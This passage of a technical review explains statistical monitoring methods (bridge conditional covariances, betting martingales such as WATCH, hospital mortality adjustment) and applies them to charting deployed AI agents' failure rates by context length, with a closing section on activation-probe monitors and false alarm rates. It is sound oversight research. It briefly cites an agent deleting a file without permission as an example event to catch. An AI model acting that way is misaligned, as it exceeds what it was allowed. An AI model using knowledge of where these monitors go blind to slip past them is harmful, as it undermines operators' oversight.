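The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The published percentages match counts over the 5,429 hours of the reference period, so the researchers appear to have counted false alarms in the same data they used to fit the models and set the limits. Over that period, a chart that met its target would give between five and eight false alarms. At κ = 0.2, chance could explain the differences between the counts of 6, 9 and 11, and at κ = 0.1 the conditional method had the most false alarms. Its clearest advantage is at κ = 1, but there the chart has no memory, so resetting it after an alarm has no effect and a single cold spell can be counted as many alarms.

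The detection test also has only about four unloaded days between the reference period and the first sandbag, and the analysis ends before the bags came off the bridge. A seasonal change that the temperature sensor did not capture could therefore have caused some of the signals. The chart did rise higher under the heaviest load, which suggests it was responding at least partly to the sandbags.

An earlier analysis of the same load test shows how much the counts depend on the set-up. *Monitoring Confounder-adjusted Principal Component Scores with an Application to Load Test Data* (Neumann, 2025) charted the scores directly, with an intended run length of about 370 hours. At κ = 0.2, the conditional method gave 94 false alarms, compared with 119 after dropping the first component and 269 after subtracting the mean. A run length of 370 hours would imply only about 15 false alarms. Perhaps the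 chart kept running after each alarm instead of resetting, so that each hour above the limit counted as a separate alarm. The conditional method detected 100% of the loaded hours, while the others detected 3.3% and 8.6%.

### Temperatures with little data

The two simpler treatments gave false alarms in early December, when it was below 5 °C. The conditional chart did not signal then, but it gave a false alarm in mid-October, at around 10 °C. Neumann and colleagues suggest that it had too little data near that temperature. The reference period had few hours between 10 °C and 15 °C, and they had already raised the bandwidth for this reason. Their selection method had suggested a bandwidth of 0.1 to 0.3 °C, which would have given almost no weight to an hour just one degree away.

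Confidence intervals should reveal such gaps, but they can fail where data are scarcest. *Confidence Intervals for Conditional Covariances of Natural Frequencies* (Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss, 2025) reports simulations in which intervals meant to contain the true covariance 95% of the time did so almost always above 0 °C but far too rarely below it. With few cold hours in the data, the estimates were biased towards zero, so the intervals were centred on the wrong value.

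Adding more environmental variables makes the gaps larger, because some combinations of values may never occur in the reference period. In June 2026, Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss extended the conditional method to several variables at once in *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring Through Conditional Covariances*. For the Hamburg bridge, they used concrete temperature, asphalt temperature and humidity. They compared five ways to estimate the covariances: the kernel, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a neural network and two additive models.

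The simpler, additive model gives each variable its own effect on each covariance and sums these effects. The interaction model also allows the effect of one variable to depend on another, so the effect of humidity can change with temperature. In the unloaded weeks just after the reference period, 13 ten-minute readings exceeded the limit under the additive model and 65 did under the interaction model. About one reading in 1,000 should have exceeded the limit, or roughly three in those weeks, so both models gave more false alarms on new data than intended. Neumann and colleagues think the interaction model did worse because those weeks had combinations of temperature and humidity that were rare or absent in the reference period. The interaction model also flagged fewer readings than the additive model once the sandbags were in place.

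The researchers also tested the methods on KW51, a steel railway bridge near Leuven in Belgium, using its natural vibration frequencies. These vary much more in the cold, and standard methods give clusters of false alarms. All five tested methods largely avoided the clusters and still detected a change when engineers began refitting the bridge in May 2019. The random forest signalled first, one to three days before the others, although it had been the least accurate in simulations. The best method can therefore differ between settings, so an operator with several covariates would need to compare methods on data not used to fit them.

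### Do agent metrics become more variable in long sessions?

Response time, tool errors, refusals and monitor scores may likewise become more variable and more correlated in long sessions. An agent that gets stuck might repeat failed calls, which would raise its response time, tool errors and monitor scores together, and this has more chances to happen in a long session. A joint chart that used one covariance matrix for all sessions could then give false alarms on long sessions and miss problems in short ones.

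The covariance of agent metrics may change with session length, but no published study seems to have measured this. Part of the change follows from arithmetic. If the failure rate rises from 1% in short sessions to 8% in long ones, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no failure rises from 0.10 to 0.27. Any change in the spread of response times and monitor scores, or in any of the correlations, has to be measured.

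The closest studies each address part of the question. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same task differed more when agents took more actions, and that length explained 67% of the variation in these differences across 24 test conditions. When agents were asked for at most two, at least five or at least eight actions, the results for one model, Qwen3, changed steadily with length, which suggests that length was partly the cause. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines a "variance amplification factor", the variance of success on long tasks divided by that on short ones, but it covers only one metric and measures length by task duration rather than context. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), accuracy fell as the description of the agent's environment grew, while the number of tool calls and the length of their output rose until about 96,000 tokens and then levelled off.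 These are averages, which can move together across lengths even if the metrics are unrelated among sessions of the same length.

An operator could test the hypothesis with a method that engineers used on a ship. Schlumbohm, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Effect Compensation in SHM through Conditional Covariances*, studied 36 strain sensors on the icebreaker Polarstern during a year in the Arctic. They compared the correlations between sensors on the coldest quarter of days with those on the warmest quarter. The correlations differed, even after the researchers subtracted each sensor's trend with temperature. The operator could make the same comparison between the shortest and longest quarters of an agent's sessions, after subtracting each metric's average at each length. If the correlations matched, adjusting the averages and variances would be enough.

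The longest sessions would correspond to the hours near 10 °C. At each length, four metrics have four averages but ten variances and covariances, which take more data to estimate well. If 100 long sessions showed a correlation of 0.3 between response time and tool errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.47.

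## Monitors for machine learning: fixed, moving and covariate-aware baselines

The surgical and bridge charts compare new cases with a fixed reference period, which is harder to justify for a deployed language model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that prompts, users, searchable documents, tools and the model itself can change after release, and that many of these changes do no harm. Researchers have tried moving the baseline with the process, testing only whether failures exceed a tolerated level, and using the inputs to adjust the test or decide which outcomes to check.

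### A baseline that moves with the agents

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five GPT-4o mini agents that each had a memory of questions and answers and learned from each other. The correct answers to 40 questions never changed, while the answers to ten others changed from time to time, like the answer to a question about today's weather. Agents that never updated their memory fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, roughly what guessing would achieve, so the agents had to keep changing to stay useful.

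To chart the whole group, the researchers reduced its answers at each step to a single number:

1. Ask every agent the same 50 questions at every step.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar lists.
3. Compare every agent at every step with every other agent and step, and place them all on a line so that the distances between them reflect how much their answers differ.
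4. Measure how far the group as a whole moved between each pair of steps, and place the steps on a second line in the same way.

The researchers charted the positions on the second line as a trajectory with ordinary control limits. When they set the limits from steps 100 to 300, the trajectory later drifted below them and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning new answers. When they recalculated the limits at every step from the previous 200 steps, the trajectory mostly stayed within them.

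Helm and colleagues also proved that if a process shifts once and stays there, a chart with a moving baseline is more likely to raise an alarm only for the length of its window. With a 200-step window, the baseline comes entirely from the new state after 200 steps, whether or not that state is harmless. A moving baseline also adjusts to slow deterioration.

The method is not yet ready for live use. The researchers fitted the trajectory to all steps at once, so each position depended partly on later answers. A live version would need to fix the scale using a reference period, which brings back some dependence on old data.

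### Testing whether the risk is too high

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore a change in the data unless it makes the model noticeably worse. Their test checks whether the failure rate in use exceeds the original rate by more than a tolerance the operator chooses, however the inputs change.

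The test needs a label for each case, giving its true outcome. It calculates an upper bound on the original failure rate from labelled reference data, then updates a lower bound on the failure rate in deployment after each new labelled case. It signals when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence bounds that hold at every look at the data, so the chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below a chosen level however long monitoring lasts. This is a stricter guarantee than a long average run length, which still allows a false alarm eventually. The bounds are wider than an ordinary confidence interval, which would not work here because it allows for only one look. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested the common practice of repeating a standard 5% significance test after every observation and found false alarms in 75% of data streams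 where nothing had changed.

In one experiment, they trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, set the tolerance at 10 percentage points of extra error, and then distorted the digits in several ways. Only moving the digits within the image consistently raised the error enough to trigger the test, although people would find that distortion the easiest to handle. A monitor that signalled on any visible change would have reacted to all the distortions.

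If the data keep changing, the test tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began. A long period of good results can then delay an alarm, as on the surgical display that never resets. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This takes much more computation and guarantees only a minimum average run length.

### A bet that should not pay

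Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, explain this kind of test as a series of bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets that the failure rate is above the tolerated level, ε. After t cases, the bettor's wealth is:

Mₜ = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε))

Here z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and λ is the size of the bet, which the bettor must choose before seeing the outcome. With ε at 5% and λ at 2, a failure multiplies the bettor's wealth by 2.9 and a success by 0.9. If 5% of sessions fail, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. If fewer fail, the bettor should expect to lose.

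A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, and a test martingale uses the bettor's wealth as evidence that something has changed. A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units while the failure rate stays at or below the tolerated level. An operator can therefore raise an alarm at 100 units with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. If the failure rate rises to 15%, the wealth in this example would typically reach 100 units after about 66 sessions.

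The risk-adjusted scores on the surgical CUSUM are logarithms of fair bets like these, with the odds set separately for each patient.

### Adapting the bet to new inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to detect a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. It builds on the conformal test martingale. This method scores how unusual each case is, for instance by the size of the model's prediction error, and ranks the score among those of reference cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so betting on the next rank should not be profitable.

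The bet can also win when the change is harmless. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, and its patients become younger on average. Sepsis is easier to predict in young patients, so the errors shrink and the ranks change, but no alarm is needed.

WATCH deals with this by reweighting the reference cases to match the new inputs. If an input x had frequency f(x) in the reference period and now has frequency g(x), its weight is proportional to g(x)/f(x). A classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones estimates this ratio. The bet should then win only if outcomes have changed for the same inputs, or if the weights are wrong, as they must be when the new inputs have no counterpart in the reference data.

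WATCH uses a separate bet on the inputs alone to determine when to start reweighting and to help with diagnosis. If the main bet signals while the inputs look unchanged, the likely cause is concept shift. If both bets signal, Prinster and colleagues diagnose an extreme covariate shift. This diagnosis could mislead an operator if a model update coincides with longer sessions, since both bets might signal even though the update caused the harm.

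In a test on medical spending data, the researchers changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases without making the predictions less reliable. The standard method raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted one did not. On photographs, the weighted method tolerated mild brightening and raised an alarm when the change became severe.

The researchers also changed how outcomes depended on inputs in three data sets. With a 1% lifetime chance of a false alarm, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to signal, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas' test. Much of this advantage disappeared when both methods were instead set to run for an average of 20,000 cases before a false alarm. WATCH then took an average of 102 cases, compared with 111 for the other test, on one data set, 156 compared with 154 on another, and 143 compared with 193 on the third.

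The theory behind WATCH assumes that the next case does not depend on the order of earlier ones, a condition that Prinster and colleagues added in a later correction. Agent sessions could violate this condition, for instance when a user starts a session to continue the previous one.

### Buying labels when the inputs change

Outcomes are often expensive to label. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), the most common way to monitor language model applications is to measure the quality of their outputs, often with another language model as the judge. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the labeling cost by combining true labels with synthetic ones. Operators can also use the inputs, which they already have, to decide when labels are worth paying for.

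Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, shows why a monitor should not raise an alarm just because the inputs have shifted. A model trained on Californian census records to predict income had an error rate of 17.1% in California. The inputs shifted by a similar amount in Washington, DC, and South Dakota, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

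Cao's rule compares the average inputs in each block of a few hundred cases with the reference. If they look different, it requests the label of every case in the next block. It uses only the labels to decide whether to raise an alarm, by betting that the error rate exceeds a tolerated level of 20.1%.

The advantage of this rule comes from waiting less. Suppose an operator can afford to label 1% of cases and checks every hundredth one. If the model gets worse just after a check, 99 cases pass before the next label can reveal anything. Cao proved that no rule based only on past labels can avoid this kind of wait. If the budget is a share b of cases, the worst-case delay is at least about:

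log A / h + 1/b

A sets how strict the false alarm control is, and h measures how much evidence each label gives that the error rate is too high. The first term is the delay even if the operator labels every case. The second is the extra wait, which is 100 cases at a 1% budget and 500 at 0.2%. A change in the inputs can remove most of that wait by triggering labelling straight away.

The table shows the average number of cases each rule needed to detect the higher error rate in South Dakota. Buying every label from the start took 878 cases.

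| Label budget before the change | Labelling triggered by inputs | Labelling based on past labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,156 | 4,260 |
| 0.5% | 1,225 | 6,800 |
| 0.2% | 1,293 | 16,706 |

The gaps are much larger than 1/b, so the proof accounts for only a small part of them. The rest comes from the particular rules Cao tested. It is an open question whether a better rule based on past labels could come close to the theoretical minimum.

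The budget applies only while the inputs look normal. After the harmless move to Washington, DC, the input-triggered rule requested between 99.79% and 99.87% of the labels for 200,000 cases. It gave no false alarms in Cao's tests of a similar harmless change, but it would have used up any realistic budget. A variant that updates its reference once the labels show that the error rate is acceptable requested only about 2% of the labels in Washington. Cao tested this variant only on the income data.

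The rule also often misses cases where the model gets worse but the inputs stay the same, as can happen after a silent update. Cao simulated this by flipping some of the outcomes, which raised the error rate to 27%. At a 0.5% budget, the input-triggered rule missed the change in 316 of 500 runs. A hybrid that used half the budget for input-triggered labelling and half for labelling based on past results detected the change in every run, but took about twice as long as using the full budget for labelling based on past results. The hybrid is therefore safer than the input-triggered rule for an operator who mainly wants to catch bad updates.

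Li viewed covariate triggers less favourably. In tests on language model outputs, a cheap judge scored every output and a strong judge scored a sample. Detecting a decline with a trigger based on the cheap judge's scores cost 87% to 89% as much as using the strong judge every time. That figure fell to 21% to 28% when Li instead bought more strong judgements as evidence of a decline accumulated, but detection was slower. Covariates help only if they change when the harm occurs. The inputs in Cao's harmful cases changed clearly, whereas the cheap judge could not detect the type of decline that Li introduced.

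The strong judge can change too. Li periodically has it rescore a fixed set of examples with human labels, so that a shift in those scores indicates a change in the judge rather than the product. This check identified a silent update of the judge in all 60 runs. But if the fixed examples are short and the judge is less accurate on long transcripts, a move to longer sessions would look like a decline in the product.

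### A sudden move to longer sessions

The invented example from the first section, with 2,000 sessions a week, shows how these methods differ. In one scenario, longer sessions raise the failure rate from 1.85% to 3.45%, although the agent is unchanged. In the other, the failure rate in long sessions doubles, but a move to shorter sessions hides the increase. The tolerated level in the table is 2.85%, one percentage point above the reference rate.

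| Method | Longer sessions, same agent | Shorter sessions, worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Signals in about 19 weeks out of 20 | Unlikely to signal |
| Limits from the last 20 weeks | Signals at first, then stops | Unlikely to signal |
| Test of tolerated risk, every session labelled | Signals after about four weeks at best | Does not signal, barring a false alarm |
| WATCH, with length as an input | Should not signal if the reference covers the new lengths | Can signal, but slowly |
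| Input-triggered labelling, with length as an input | Buys nearly every label, then signals | Buys nearly every label without signalling |

With the moving limits, the chance of a signal would be about 95% in the first week of longer sessions, then roughly 60%, 20% and 5% in the next three, because each new week raises the average and widens the limits. The chance would fall just as quickly after a sudden decline in the agent that raised the rate by the same amount. Helm and colleagues' chart might not react to longer sessions, because it is always based on the same 50 questions. The operator would have to ask them at the end of real sessions for session length to affect the answers directly.

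The test of tolerated risk correctly detects that users see more failures, but it does not show whether the agent caused them. With a tolerance of two points instead of one, it would probably not signal. The main problem with input-triggered labelling is the amount of review it requires. At a 1% budget, the operator normally reviews 20 sessions a week, but would have to review almost 2,000 after either change in length.

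WATCH comes closest to separating changes in the agent from changes in the mix of session lengths. In the first scenario, it would give each long reference session five times its original weight, because the share of long sessions rises from 5% to 25%. This uneven weighting would make 2,000 reference sessions about as informative as 1,000 equally weighted ones. If a larger context window allowed sessions longer than any in the reference period, WATCH would have no comparable reference sessions to reweight and could raise an alarm even though the agent had not changed.

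In the second scenario, only 30 long sessions arrive each week. Even an ideal bet on a doubling of their failure rate would need about 130 long sessions, or more than four weeks, to reach 100 units. WATCH's more general bet would probably take longer.

A simpler alternative is to run a separate test for each length band. Li ran separate tests by topic, and they detected a mild decline confined to one topic that a pooled test never detected. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 1% with three bands, each bet would have to reach 300 units instead of 100, which takes about a quarter more evidence.

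No published study appears to have tested any of these methods with context length as the covariate. Podkopaev and Ramdas used simulated data and distorted images, Prinster and colleagues used images and tabular data, and Cao used simulated data and census records. Prinster and colleagues name AI agents as a subject for future work. Li's tests come closest to an operator's setting because they score language model outputs, but they group those outputs by topic.

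## When adjustment hides a real harm

Adjusting for a covariate can make a comparison less fair than the raw figures. English hospitals had a long dispute over whether this was true of the hospital standardised mortality ratio, which Brian Jarman and colleagues introduced in 1999. The ratio is a hospital's deaths divided by the number expected for patients like its own, multiplied by 100, so 120 means 20% more deaths than expected. The Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London developed the method further, and the company Dr Foster Intelligence published the ratios every year as a guide to the quality of care.

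### The constant risk fallacy

The expected deaths come from models of patients across the country, which assume that a covariate carries the same risk in every hospital. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) shows how this can go wrong with an invented example. Hospitals A and B each treat 7,000 patients with the same illnesses, equally well, and 1,500 die in each. Hospital A records all of its patients' other illnesses, so its expected deaths are 1,500 and its ratio is 100. Hospital B leaves many of these illnesses out, so its patients look healthier on paper, its expected deaths are only 743, and its ratio is 202. The adjustment made Hospital B look twice as deadly as Hospital A, although the raw counts gave a fair comparison.

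This error, called the constant risk fallacy, can occur even with perfect records. Some hospitals admit people with minor problems as emergencies. The model assigns these patients the same risk of death as emergency patients elsewhere, so a hospital that admits many of them looks better than it is.

Mohammed and colleagues then tested whether each covariate's link with death at four West Midlands hospitals, with ratios from 88 to 143, differed from its link in the national model. They found no significant difference for sex or social deprivation, but they did find one for the score for other illnesses, which runs from 0 to 6. Over that full range, the odds of death rose by up to 50% more than the model predicted at one hospital and 39% less at another. For emergency admission, the odds were between 38% and 355% higher than the model predicted.

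Differences in recording and admission practices seemed to explain part of this. The hospital with the ratio of 88 recorded the most diagnoses per patient. In one year, 20.4% of its emergency admissions ended on the day they began, compared with 11.0% at the hospital with the ratio of 143. Across the four hospitals, 4.6% of these same-day patients died, compared with 10.7% of other emergency patients. But a covariate's link with death can also differ between hospitals because one treats some patients worse, in which case its high ratio is justified. Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical method can separate these explanations.

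### The case for the ratios

Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, replied that the two-hospital example was extreme and artificial, and that what matters is how much real ratios change. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010* gives this some support. Leaving other illnesses out of the model moved the ratio by more than 5 points in only 16% of hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. In an online comment on their later work, Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011), in *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, argued that a screening tool does not need to distinguish 118 from 122. Whether that difference matters depends on where the alarm limit is. The same researchers found in *Hospital standardized mortality ratios* that even modest changes in the ratio could move a significant minority of hospitals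 relative to their control limits.

Adjustment may still mislead an operator who follows one agent over time. Wright and Shojania (2009), in *Measuring the quality of hospital care*, thought the fallacy mattered less when a hospital is compared with its own past, because the link between a covariate and death should stay fairly constant for a few years. The record of the Mid Staffordshire trust counts against this. Its mortality ratio fell steadily from a peak of 138 in early 2006 because expected deaths had risen, while its raw death rate rose slightly until early 2008. The average score for other illnesses rose from 2.8 to 4.7 in two years. Bottle and colleagues attribute some of the rise in expected deaths to changes in recording and consider a real change in the patients unlikely.

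After Dr Foster published a ratio of 127 for the trust in 2007, managers put much of their effort into finding out whether poor records explained it. A government regulator investigated the trust in 2008 and found that poor care had led to unnecessary deaths. The high ratio had therefore reflected a real problem, and the first part of its fall did not show that care had improved. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* reports that the 2009 hospital guide listed the trust among the most improved in England, with a ratio of 19.87 for broken hips. The trust attributed that figure to "substantially improved coding procedures".

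An agent's recorded session lengths can also increase without any change in the text. If a new model splits the same text into 30% more tokens, some sessions will move into a longer band, expected failures will rise, and the adjusted chart will make it look as if the agent has improved. Mohammed and colleagues identify risky covariates by asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. The operator can ask whether a session's recorded length would change if the same request went to the previous version of the agent. The number of characters in a user's document would not change, but the number of tokens might, and so might the length of anything the agent writes.

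### Confounders and consequences

A patient's age and the document a user uploads are fixed before the surgeon or agent acts. Such a covariate can be a confounder, meaning that it affects the outcome and may change at the same time as performance does. Adjusting for it helps separate the two changes. Surgical complications and long agent outputs, however, result from the process being evaluated. Statisticians call them mediators because they lie on the path from the cause to the harm. Adjusting for a mediator hides the part of the harm that passes through it.

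Bottle and colleagues follow this principle. They advise against adjusting for hospital billing categories, because these include complications, and for a repeat operation if problems in the first made it necessary. Some variables can reflect either the patient's risk at admission or the results of treatment. Patients admitted for end-of-life care have a high risk of death that the hospital did not cause. Black (2010), in *Assessing the quality of hospitals*, describes a trust whose ratio fell from 105 to 68 when these patients were properly counted. But if staff apply the end-of-life label after treatment has gone badly, adjusting for it hides some of the deaths that the ratio should detect. Bottle and colleagues would therefore exclude patients only if end-of-life care was the plan at admission.

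For an agent, the change in the overall failure rate can be split into two parts:

R₁ − R₀ = Σ m₁(b)[r₁(b) − r₀(b)] + Σ [m₁(b) − m₀(b)]r₀(b)

m(b) is the share of sessions in length band b, r(b) is the failure rate in that band, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. The first sum is the change in failure rates within bands, which a length-adjusted chart tracks. The second sum is the effect of the change in the mix of session lengths, which the chart removes.

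Suppose the sessions in the first section's example got longer because an update made the agent write more. The failure rates within the bands stay the same, so the first sum is zero. The second sum is −0.30 × 1% + 0.10 × 3% + 0.20 × 8%, or 1.6 percentage points, which is the whole rise from 1.85% to 3.45%. With 2,000 sessions a week, the observed and expected counts on the adjusted chart are both 69 failures, so it raises no alarm, even though there would have been only 37 failures without the update.

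If users had instead brought longer work to an unchanged agent, the absence of an alarm on the chart would be correct. The counts in each band would be the same in both cases, so no analysis of the counts can tell the operator which case applies.

Adjustment does even worse if the extra text has no effect on failures. There would still be 37 failures a week, but the chart's expected number would be 69, so it might signal an improvement. The agent could then get worse by 32 failures a week before the observed number exceeded the expected one.

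### Adjusting only for length at the start

One remedy is to predict each session's risk from its starting context length, before the agent has written anything. The update does not change this length, so the expected number of failures would still be 37, the observed number would be 69, and the chart would probably signal within a week. If users brought longer documents instead, the expected number would rise.

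The mortality ratio uses diagnoses in a similar way. Several senior doctors may treat a patient during one stay, and the model normally uses the first doctor's diagnosis, because later ones may be complications. If the first diagnosis is vague, such as "chest pain", the model uses the next one. The starting length of a session can be just as uninformative, because a user may open with one sentence and then spend 50 turns on a large project. If more users start to work this way, the change in their requests will look like a problem with the agent on the chart.

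Length measured at the start of each turn predicts risk better, but using it brings back part of the problem. Suppose a user adds 2,000 tokens per turn, and an update raises the agent's replies from 1,000 tokens to 3,000. At the start of the tenth turn, just after the user's message, the context is now 47,000 tokens long instead of 29,000, and the agent produced all 18,000 extra tokens. The operator could count only the user's tokens, but even these may increase if a worse agent needs more corrections.

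Whether to adjust for context length also depends on what the chart is used to evaluate. A chart of the agent can adjust for the length of the operator's instructions, because they are in place before the agent acts. A chart of the whole product should not, because the adjustment would hide failures the operator caused by writing overly long instructions.

### Charting the mix beside the failures

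Another remedy is to keep the adjusted chart and add one for the covariate. *Risk Adjustment in Clinical Procedures* (Loke, 2010) proposed running four CUSUM charts together for a hospital. Two look for better or worse performance after risk adjustment, and two look for a rise or fall of 20% in the patients' average predicted risk. If each chart gives a false alarm every 200 patients on average, the four together give one about every 50 patients.

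Loke tried this on heart attack patients at one hospital. The charts signalled better performance at patients 21 and 77, worse performance at patient 91, and a higher average risk at patient 102. Loke concluded that riskier patients had caused the apparent decline and that performance had met expectations.

That conclusion is too confident, because the performance charts had already adjusted for each patient's risk. A riskier mix of patients can still make false alarms more frequent, but Loke's own calculations suggest that the effect is small. For a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the average number of patients before a false alarm fell only from 100 to 94 when average risk rose from 25% to 33%. A hospital or operator should not dismiss an adjusted alarm just because the mix has also changed.

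A chart of the mix of session lengths is more useful when the adjusted chart shows no change. In the update example, the share of long sessions jumps from 5% to 25%. This share would normally vary by chance by only about half a percentage point from week to week, so the chart would signal at once. The operator could then compare the date of the jump with the release log.

The same sensitivity causes unnecessary alarms. If the share of long sessions rose from 5% to 6.5%, replacing short ones, the chart would signal in about half of all weeks over about two extra failures a week. It would be better to chart the expected number of failures and set an alert for a rise large enough to matter. Mohammed and Stevens (2013) did something similar in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*. For a trust whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118, they plotted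 observed and expected deaths separately to show which had changed.

Neither plot identifies the cause. NHS England's *Primary diagnosis coding* (2025) has the same limitation. It accompanies the official mortality indicator and reports how often a patient's main diagnosis is only a symptom or sign. A high share of such diagnoses may mean poor data, slow diagnosis or a different kind of patient.

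### A fixed mix and the raw rate

The operator can also report what the failure rate would be if the length mix had stayed the same. This method, called direct standardisation, weights each band's current failure rate by that band's share in the reference period. For the update, the standardised rate is still 1.85%, while the raw rate is 3.45%. Users are experiencing more failures, and the change in mix accounts for the increase, but the two rates don't show who caused that change.

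Results are also easier to compare with a fixed mix than with a ratio of observed to expected failures. Suppose failures in long sessions double to 16%. With the original mix, the ratio is 2.25/1.85, or 122 on the hospital scale. With the longer mix, it is 5.45/3.45, or 158, although the agent's failure rate at each session length is the same. The standardised rate is 2.25% in both cases. Evans, Seaton and Manktelow (2013), in *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, studied this problem in neonatal units, whose patients differ because the units provide different levels of care.

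Standardising the rate adds random variation when an important band has few sessions. In the first section's other scenario, where a move to shorter sessions hides a decline in the agent's performance, the standardised rate correctly rises to 2.25%. But with 30 long sessions a week, a chart of the standardised rate with the usual limits would signal in only about one week out of 25.

If a band is empty, the operator cannot calculate the rate without further assumptions. *Direct risk standardisation* found that each of 146 English hospitals had no patients for some combinations of covariates. The paper proposes standardising by predicted risk instead. Two of the eight worst hospitals under the conventional method were not among the worst 40 under the new one.

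The table compares the remedies for three causes of the same shift to longer sessions. For the case where users bring longer documents, we assume that starting length fully predicts the extra failures.

| Weekly figure | Users bring longer documents | Users take more turns | The update makes the agent write more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed failures | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Expected from final length | 69 | 69 | 69 |
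| Expected from starting length | 69 | 37 | 37 |
| Share of long sessions | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Raw failure rate | 3.45% | 3.45% | 3.45% |
| Rate for the standard mix | 1.85% | 1.85% | 1.85% |
| Agent's tokens per turn | About the same | About the same | Higher |

Only the last row distinguishes the effect of the update from the effect of users taking more turns, and it is weak evidence because users who ask for bigger pieces of work will also get longer replies. A randomized trial would be more reliable. If the operator randomly assigns half of all new sessions to the new version, both halves will have similar users, and the operator can compare their failure rates without adjusting for length. With 1,000 sessions a week in each half, a gap of 1.6 percentage points would be about 2.2 standard errors after one week and 3.2 after two. The trial requires access to the old version, which the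 operator may lose if the provider updates the model without notice.

Replaying old conversations, as OpenAI did to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, would not reveal this harm. In a replay, the model writes only the last turn, so it never has to work with the long context it would have created.

### Expected and acceptable failure rates

Even a correct adjustment is open to an ethical objection, because users bear the unadjusted risk. Someone whose long session fails loses the same work whether or not a model predicted the failure. In the reference period, 8% of long sessions failed, so that rate counts as normal on the adjusted chart.

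Adjustment shows where a change came from, but it does not make the level of harm acceptable. Official guidance on hospital deaths in England takes this position. NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* describes expected deaths as a statistical construct based on average figures for England, and states that the indicator does not directly measure quality of care. NHS Digital calls a high value a "smoke alarm" that needs investigation, and warns against treating "as expected" as satisfactory.

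This answers the objection only if somebody also judges whether the level itself is acceptable. The mortality ratio can't be used for that, because Bottle and colleagues' unit recalculates it every year against the current national average. If care became equally worse everywhere, the average ratio would still be 100. An operator who fits a new length curve after every update has the same problem, because each new curve makes the latest failure rate the expected one.

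Adjustment can also hide unequal treatment, even when the covariate is fixed in advance. Bottle and colleagues note that adjusting for deprivation may conceal a hospital's failure to meet the needs of its disadvantaged patients. Similarly, customers who regularly upload long contracts or medical records could get worse service for years while a chart adjusted for context length remains in control.

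The operator therefore needs a maximum failure rate for each band, based on how much a failure harms the user rather than on past performance. The agent in the invented example would have exceeded a 5% maximum in long sessions from the first week, before anything had changed. The operator would have to improve the agent, limit session length as Microsoft did with Bing, or stop giving the agent such work until the rate fell.

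## Building a length-adjusted chart for a fleet of agents

The surgical chart works for agents with few changes. Context length replaces the Parsonnet score, and a failed session replaces a death. The procedure below adjusts for length alone, but the same steps work with other covariates, such as earlier errors and inherited history. The numbers are illustrative, and operators would replace them with figures from their own logs.

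### The procedure

1. Log the context length before every action, along with the model version, the session, the job it belongs to, and any summarising or clearing of the context.
2. Choose whether to score sessions or actions.
3. Estimate the risk of failure at each length, separately for each model version, from a reference period.
4. Score each new outcome against the risk predicted for its length.
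5. Set the alarm limit according to how many false alarms staff can investigate.
6. Keep sessions of rarely seen lengths off the chart and have people review them.
7. After a release, score the new version against the old risk curve before fitting a new one.

Actions are the better unit for events that happen at a known moment, such as deleting a file without permission, because the operator can use the context length just before the event. Sessions are better for outcomes that are clear only at the end, such as whether a program works. Since an agent can lengthen its own sessions, the operator should compare a chart based on final length with one based on starting length.

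The unit also determines what a false alarm rate means. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studied monitors that read a model's internal activations. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks on one harmless task produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Under the same independence assumption, a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of actions would flag about 10% of harmless sessions with 20 actions and 87% of those with 400.

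Alarm limits do not always carry over to new data. On one agent benchmark, Gao's limits were set for a 10% false alarm rate but produced rates of 18.7% to 20% on the test tasks. To be 95% confident of a false alarm rate of at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a limit, and needs that many in every length band if each band has its own limit.

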